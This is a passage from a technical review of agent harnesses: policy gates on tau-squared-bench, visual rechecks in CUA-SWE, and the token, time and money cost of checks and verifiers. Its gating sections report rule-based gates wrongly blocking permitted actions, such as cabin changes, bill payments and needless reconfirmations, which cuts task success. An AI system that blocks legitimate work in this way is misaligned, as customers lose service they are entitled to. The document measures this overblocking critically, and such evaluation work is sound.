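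pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. An agent that succeeds four times out of five has a pass^1 of 80% and a pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%. With the gate, pass^3 on the airline tasks rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which is significant.

The airline result needs some care because the gated agent made only a third as many changes as the ungated one. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, and an agent that does nothing to the database may pass those. With the gate, a second agent, Llama 3.3 70B, passed 117 of 250 runs (46.8%), up from 22.8% without it. But it made only 28 changes across all 250 runs, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change to the data. The gate clearly prevented harmful changes, but these scores provide little evidence about whether it helps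 an agent carry out permitted ones.

### Valid calls that the gate blocked

Counting wrongly blocked calls requires interpreting the policy. Yu and colleagues applied the compiled rules to runs recorded without a gate. In the runs that passed the benchmark, the rules would have blocked 109 calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, classified 57 of them as permissible.

In 48 of the 57 cases, the customer had said yes once to several announced changes, but the gate required a separate yes for each. According to the records, the gate was right in six other cases. The remaining three were real mistakes, and the researchers found a fourth among the refusals that the judge had endorsed. All four blocked a cabin change on a basic-economy ticket, which the airline's policy allows. About 4% of all refusals were plainly wrong, and whether another 44% were wrong depends on how strictly one reads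 the confirmation rule. A needless request for a second confirmation annoys the customer, who can still answer it in a word, but the agent has no way to comply with the gate's cabin rule.

A compiled rule can also reverse the policy. One telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. In a replay of old runs, this rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Any company with logs of past conversations could run this test before enforcing a rule.

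How much legitimate work a rule blocks also depends on the job. In a set of banking tasks, the gate allowed payments only to recipients whom the customer had named or paid before. This stopped every transfer to an attacker's account, but it also blocked a genuine bill payment because the account number appeared only on the bill. In another set of office tasks, where agents often have to act on names and addresses they find by reading, the success rate when there was no attack fell by as much as 76 points.

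*LEANGUARD* (2026) relies more on people. A model drafts rules in Lean, and the researchers review and correct them by hand. For τ²-bench, this produced 45 rules covering 43 tools. Two of the rules are stricter than the written policy, so the researchers count the calls those two block separately rather than as prevented violations.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) leaves the decision to a second model, which checks each call that would change data and tells the agent what to fix. Such a model can correctly treat one "yes" as approval for three changes, but it can also get simple facts wrong. The judge model in the NOMOS study classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this kind of verifier, task success didn't differ significantly from the gate's, but the average conversation took 74% longer.

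### Repairing software the agent can see running

Some coding tasks also have to be checked on screen. For example, a game character may fall through a platform even though the program starts without an error. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains 105 repair tasks of this kind. In its hybrid condition, agents can both edit the code and operate the running application through screenshots, clicks and key presses.

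The researchers reviewed 116 hybrid runs in which the agent edited the code. In 83, the agent had observed the relevant behaviour before its first edit. They also noted whether the agent observed the behaviour again after its last edit, with the edited version running. The success rates below are weighted to represent all the runs they sampled from.

| | Observed before editing | Last edit rechecked: yes / no / unclear | Success if rechecked | Success if not |
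|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 19 of 32 | 24 / 7 / 1 | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Games | 14 of 31 | 7 / 11 / 13 | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| Server operations | 32 of 32 | 23 / 9 / 0 | 68.1% | 5.9% |
| Mobile | 18 of 21 | 10 / 11 / 0 | 83.7% | 10.6% |

One web task shows how a recheck can help. GPT-6 Astra fixed object resizing in a drawing program, then dragged the object beyond its frame and found that it could no longer select the object. It fixed that problem too and passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed only the resizing and failed.

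### Why forcing the recheck might not produce the gain

The agents chose whether to look again, and Wang and colleagues warn that the model and the difficulty of the task may affect both that choice and the result. The 40-point difference on web tasks therefore does not show that a forced recheck would add 40 points.

Failure can also cause a missing recheck. Runs have a limit, such as 60 responses on mobile tasks, and an agent that is still trying repairs when it reaches the limit leaves its last edit unchecked. On mobile tasks, 19 of 21 agents rechecked at least one edit, but only 10 rechecked their last one.

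The measure is also biased towards repairs that worked. If a recheck exposes a fault, the agent usually edits the code again, and the recheck no longer covers the last edit. Agents that stop right after a recheck are mostly those satisfied with what they saw. Forcing the other agents to recheck would help only if they recognised the fault and could repair it.

The scoring rules also link screenshot use to success, because a web or mobile repair counts only if the agent used screenshots. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct patches for half of the web tasks but got credit for none. However, this rule doesn't explain the gap on web tasks, which is even wider when judged by the patches alone, at 61.3% against 5.7%.

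Such associations can be misleading. In the same data, GPT-6 Astra's failed web runs contained a median of 17.5 on-screen actions, and its successful ones contained 6. Hard tasks take more actions, so there is little reason to expect that a harness that limited its clicks would make it succeed more often.

Comparing agents with and without screen access gives better evidence because it uses the same models and tasks. When the instructions or code contained all the requirements, screen access made almost no difference on average. Eight models resolved 23.9% of the web tasks both with and without it, while their success rate on games was 10.0% with it and 10.6% without it. When some requirements appeared only in the application or in a picture, screen access added 42.0 percentage points on web tasks and 23.6 on games. Seeing the screen therefore helped mainly by showing agents what to build.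 The effect varied by model, however. On the 22 web tasks with complete written requirements, GPT-6 Astra resolved 6 without screen access and 12 with it, while the screenshot rule lowered some other models' results.

In games, the screen may also show too little to reveal a fault. On a task called Core Ball, an agent replayed the game after its repair and everything appeared to work, but the patch failed the hidden tests, partly because it registered an impact one simulation step late. The small difference for games is uncertain, though, because 13 of the 31 game runs were unclear.

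The forced final checks in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* changed average scores by only a few points, but they were tested on command-line and bug-fixing tasks. To measure the effect on visual tasks, a harness could randomly select half of the runs and block those agents from finishing until they had tried the changed behaviour on screen. The harness should restart the application before this check. In one CUA-SWE run, the code passed the agent's own checks while the browser still showed the old fault, apparently because it had loaded an outdated version.

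## What a check costs in tokens, time and money

Before editing the date parser, the agent might also open the settings file to check whether it overrides the format. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so this extra read makes the model process everything the agent has already seen again. The file's text then stays in the conversation, and the provider bills for it again at each later turn.

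### The price of one inspection

Let *H* be the number of tokens already in the conversation, *n* the length of the result, *o* the length of the model's output and *R* the number of turns that remain. The provider charges *p_c* per token of cached input, *p_i* for new input and *p_o* for output. One added inspection then costs

cost = *H*·*p_c* + *n*·*p_i* + *o*·*p_o* + *n*·*R*·*p_c*.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. With 60,000 tokens of conversation, a 3,000-token result, 300 tokens of output and 30 turns to go, the bill looks like this:

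| | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the conversation once more (*H*) | $0.012 | $0.480 |
| Reading the result for the first time (*n*) | $0.024 | $0.024 |
| Writing the tool call (*o*) | $0.012 | $0.012 |
| Carrying the result through 30 turns (*n*·*R*) | $0.018 | $0.720 |
| Total | $0.066 | $1.236 |

An early inspection costs more than a late one because the agent carries its result through more turns. At these prices, carrying a result for 40 turns costs as much as reading it the first time. If cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, it takes ten turns.

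A model with lower input and output prices can therefore cost more to run checks on. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses a price list in which Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5 for input and $25 for output, both less than Fable 5.2, but $0.50 for cache reads. The same inspection costs almost $0.10 on Opus 4.8.

The formula leaves out the charge for writing to the cache. Anthropic's 2025 documentation lists this charge as 1.25 times the input price for text cached for five minutes and twice the input price for text cached for an hour. Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same multiples. If they also hold for Fable 5.2, the total rises to $0.072 with five-minute caching or $0.090 with one-hour caching. The tool call also stays in the conversation, which adds less than half a cent.

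It also assumes that the cache lasts until the check finishes. If a test suite runs longer than that, the next call processes all 60,000 tokens at full price, which costs $0.48 instead of $0.012. On 4 November 2026, Anthropic extended a safeguard against this to all providers. Claude Code's background subagents now move a shell command to the background after three minutes so the cache doesn't expire while the command runs.

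Finally, the formula doesn't account for how a check changes the rest of the run. A check that reveals the settings file early may save ten turns of work on the wrong file, and one that returns a confusing result may add ten.

### When a check pays for itself

A check pays when

fall in the probability of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

If an error causes $2 of rework, a check that costs $0.066 has to lower the probability of an error by 3.3 percentage points to break even. Without caching, the check would have to lower that probability by 62 points, which few checks could do.

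The error rate can fall by 3.3 points only if the agent is wrong fairly often. For example, if the agent gets 10% of such edits wrong, the check exposes half of those errors, and the agent repairs two thirds of the exposed errors, the check just breaks even. It loses money if the agent also misreads some results and spoils a few correct edits.

The $2 should include only the error's cost beyond that of repairing it now, because the agent has to do some rework either way. That rework can cost more than the check, as it did with Anthropic's music program.

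If an error wastes an hour of a developer's time, worth say $50, the check breaks even by lowering the error rate by only 0.13 percentage points, or one error in about 760 uses. Benchmark comparisons are far too coarse to detect a change that small, so a null result on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that a cheap check is a waste of money where errors are expensive.

Measuring the benefit of a check also takes many tokens. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that six runs of OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified used 3.44 billion tokens. They propose running only the tenth of the tasks whose earlier trajectories were most typical of the agent's passes or failures. This cuts token use to 345 million and keeps the median error in the estimated resolution rate below 5%. That is accurate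 enough to detect that a new prompt has broken the agent, but not to detect a gain of three points.

### Where the tokens go

Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. At list prices, cache reads made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. The median model call read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new tokens and wrote 214. In a conversation of that length, the inspection in the example would cost $0.078.

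In most benchmark measurements, agents use far more tokens or turns for reading than for testing. According to *SWE-Pruner* (2026), read operations used 76.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 67.5% of GLM-4.6's. On the larger tasks of *LoLBench* (2026), finding the relevant code took 52.4% of the uncached input tokens, averaged over 28 agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted turns instead of tokens and found that Sonnet 4.5 spent 30% of its turns on exploring the code, 34% on the fix and 17% on validation.

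When several agents work together, review can use more tokens than any other phase. *Tokenomics* (2026) found this in ChatDev, a system running on GPT-5 in which agents play the roles in a software company. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) puts the review phase at 59.4% of all tokens.

The results differ sharply in short sessions. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) traced the cost of 1,212 Claude Code sessions that averaged about ten model calls. The harness's prompt and tool definitions accounted for 74.7% of the cost, the output of commands, tests and edits for 3.3%, and the contents of retrieved files for 0.8%. The agent doesn't accumulate enough text in such a short session to outweigh the fixed prompt. A team whose agents mostly do small jobs would therefore save little by making them read less.

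### Rereading and retries

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated work in 1,200 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified. They counted a read as repeated if an earlier one had already returned all its lines, and a test as repeated if the agent ran it again without changing its patch. The table gives the average share of a task's cost spent on repeated work.

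| | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading code | 5.0% | 8.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| Rewriting a nearly identical script | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Repeating a test | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Total | 6.9% | 21.2% | 22.1% | 22.8% |

On one Django task, Claude Code ran the same test the same way eight times and kept getting the same module error. It also wrote four similar test scripts and reread 105 lines that a subagent had already retrieved. Together these steps accounted for 17% of the run.

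Some of this rereading is useful inspection. In mini-SWE-agent, an edit through the shell may fail without any message, so the agent must reread the file to find out whether it worked. Hu and colleagues found 274 to 374 rereads next to an edit for each model in mini-SWE-agent, but 56 in Claude Code, whose edit tool returns the changed text. Better tool output would remove the need for those rereads, whereas a ban on rereading would leave the agent unable to tell whether its edits worked.

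About half of Claude Code's rereads happened because the subagent returned a summary and the main agent later needed the code itself. If the subagent also returned file names and line numbers, the main agent could at least reread only the lines it needs.

### How much runs of the same task vary

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each task. The most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest run of the same model on the same task, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. The expensive runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same files. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. An agent that is already stuck will reread more, so this doesn't show that the rereading caused the failures.

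Cost also depends on the harness. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost per merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, with the same feature, model and review requirements. Variation this large hides the cost of a seven-cent check in the total bill for a few runs. A developer can measure that cost by logging the check's tokens separately and applying the formula.

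### Waiting for the result

A cheap check can be slow. A test suite that runs for four minutes and prints 200 tokens costs less than three cents if the cache doesn't expire, but the user waits as long as they would for about 40 file reads.

For a single read, nearly all of the wait comes from the extra model call. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the model's part of a step took a median of 4.9 seconds. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed Claude Code on 144 tasks and found that reads and edits took less than half a second, while shell commands averaged 4 to 6 seconds.

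Reads in separate turns add up. If each model call takes *g* seconds and each read *t* seconds, *k* reads take

*k* × (*g* + *t*) one after another, but about *g* + *t* if the model requests them all in one turn.

Ten reads would take about 54 seconds one after another, but between five and six seconds if the agent requested them all in one turn. Using one turn instead of ten also avoids nine passes over the conversation, which saves about $0.11 in the example. Agents seldom do this. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of only 1.2 tool calls per step. Requesting reads together works only when the agent knows in advance which files it needs. If it learns of the settings file by reading dates.py, it has to read dates.py first.

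In Zhu and colleagues' data, only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of all tool time. Tools took about 60% of the time between a request and the final answer. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, tests took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with GLM-4.7-Flash. Streaks of three or more runs of the same test command took 7% and 21% of the total time, respectively.

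A faster model therefore shortens only part of the wait. Anthropic offers a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much for input and output. If the model accounts for 41% of the response time, as in Zhu and colleagues' data, fast mode cuts the total wait by a quarter at most.

The harness can also run a slow check in the background while the agent continues. The result applies only to the code as it was when the check started, so if the agent has since edited dates.py, a pass doesn't show that the new version works. The harness should run the tests on a copy, store a hash of the copy's contents with the result, and rerun the affected tests if the current code no longer matches the hash.

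Verifier passes can take longer than the work they judge. On a trivial task in *Taming Scylla* (2026), the agent finished in 25 to 41 seconds, and three judges then took 128 to 178 seconds. Independent judges can run in parallel, so that the user waits only for the slowest.

Under a time limit, a slow check can make an agent fail the whole task. Many of LangChain's runs at the highest reasoning level failed because they timed out. *TensorBench* (2026) and *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) both allow two hours per task, and running a four-minute test suite ten times would use a third of that. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 took between 10 and 177 minutes to reimplement existing programs, so its longest run would have exceeded a two-hour limit even without an added check.

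### Running only the affected tests

A harness doesn't need to run every test after every edit. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes existing programs faster and tests each patch its agent submits. The system uses pytest-testmon, which records the code each test executes and selects the tests that a change affects. This cut the number of tests by 66–99% on one benchmark and 47–98% on another, compared with the full suite.

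The time saved may be smaller if the tests that still run are the slow ones. Deng and colleagues write that the selection misses no regressions, but a record of executed code may not show that a test depends on a settings file, so it would be safer to run the full suite once before the agent finishes.

The harness should choose which tests to run, because agents are poor at it. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared three repair systems. MASAI ran the tests relevant to the issue in 4% of cases and Agentless in 45%, while the third system reached 100% by running every test. A harness could use Alonso and colleagues' test map to run the related tests without an extra model call.

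### Trimming old results

With caching, deleting old results once the agent has used them usually raises the total cost, even though it reduces the last term of the cost formula. The provider can reuse the cache only up to the first changed token, so if an early result is deleted, the provider must process everything after it again at full price.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, derive the condition for a saving. Let *B* be the number of tokens deleted, *S* the number that follow them, *R* the number of remaining calls and *c* the price of cached input divided by that of new input. Deleting saves money only if

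*R*·*c*·*B* > (1 − *c*)·*S*.

Deleting tokens from an agent's context makes later calls cheaper, but the model must process everything after the deletion again, which adds a one-off cost. In one example, an agent deletes 1,000 tokens that are followed by 5,000 others. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the deletion breaks even after 45 more calls. At Fable 5.2's prices, where cached input costs one fortieth of the normal price, it takes 195 calls.

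Yang and colleagues tested this on 201 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two Qwen models. Hiding all but the latest ten tool results cut the cost by 19% and 25% when cached input had no discount, but raised it by 116% and 87% when cached input was a tenth of the price. A version that deleted results only when the inequality held cost 2–3% more than deleting nothing. It saved 13% with GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps, long enough to recover the cost of deletion.

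In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted randomly chosen parts of old turns in two agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents reread deleted file contents 1.5 to 5 times as often as contents that remained. When the two latest turns were left intact, deletion was cheaper in 26 of 42 comparisons if all input cost the same, but in none if cached input was discounted.

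Shortening tool results before they enter the conversation leaves the cache intact, but the agent may still need the text that was removed. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, the most aggressive compression removed 38.4% of the tool output and raised the bill by 6.8%. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, cutting long outputs made the agent run 60 commands instead of 52, and the cost rose by 4%.

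Giving the agent code in advance has a similar drawback. Yang and colleagues added up to about 14,000 tokens of relevant code to the prompt. The agents read and searched 18–34% less, but the runs cost 33–42% more and did not resolve measurably more tasks. The agents would never have looked at 80% of that code on their own. Supplying only the three most likely functions, about 1,200 tokens, reduced reading and searching by a third to a half as much, at roughly no extra cost.

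Written guidance has worked better than deletion. Hu and colleagues added general guidance against the three wasteful habits to the system prompt, which cut the cost per task by 8–42%. Guidance that a model wrote from its own runs saved at most 22%, because it tended to be too specific to those runs.

### Cheaper verifier models

A second model has its own cache, so its first input costs full price. In Zhu and colleagues' price list, Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Sending it the 60,000-token conversation costs $0.06, five times the cost of having Fable 5.2 read the same conversation from its cache. A cheap verifier saves money only if the harness gives it a short extract, such as the request, the patch and the relevant files.

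Suppose the extract has 20,000 tokens and the verdict 1,000. A fresh call to Fable 5.2 costs $0.20, and a call to Haiku $0.025. Fable 5.2 has to catch enough additional bad patches to justify the extra $0.175. If 30% of patches are bad and each missed one costs $2, it has to catch 29 percentage points more of them than Haiku does. If each missed one costs $50, about one percentage point more is enough. This assumes that both verifiers reject equally few good patches and that the agent repairs the bad ones they catch.

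The closest measurement in Yang and colleagues' study is for a different job, in which a second model decides which old results to shorten. Costs rose by 36% when Qwen3.6-27B did this for its own runs, but by only 2.6% when the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did it. However, the smaller model rewrote more of the results, and the share of patches that changed the right function fell from 62.2% to 58.7%. A team should therefore test a cheaper checker on its own tasks and consider its mistakes as well as its price.

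### Checking only risky actions

The break-even condition also shows which actions are worth checking. Listing a folder can do almost no damage, so checking it first gains almost nothing. If a command could delete data worth $10,000, a $0.066 check pays for itself even if it prevents only one such loss in 150,000 uses.

Checking fewer actions also saves time. If only two steps of a 15-step web task could cause harm, running the HiViG critic on just those two would add about 18 seconds instead of more than two minutes. Needless approvals can slow down coding agents. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex's tool calls took 418 hours in total, 78 of them outside the tools' own execution, and they suspect that waiting for approval explains some of the longest delays.

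Anthropic has adopted this approach for agents that developers build on its platform. Since 4 November, its setup assistant has applied a policy called "Judge risky actions" to a new agent's built-in tools by default. Anthropic gives no figures on how many checks the policy avoids or how many harmful actions it misses.

The harness still needs a way to recognise risky actions, and it can't rely on the tool's name, because the same shell tool can list a folder or erase it. A simple rule is to let a short list of read-only commands through and check everything else. Some harmless commands will be checked too, but each of those checks takes a few seconds and costs a few cents, while one missed deletion could cost more than all of them together.
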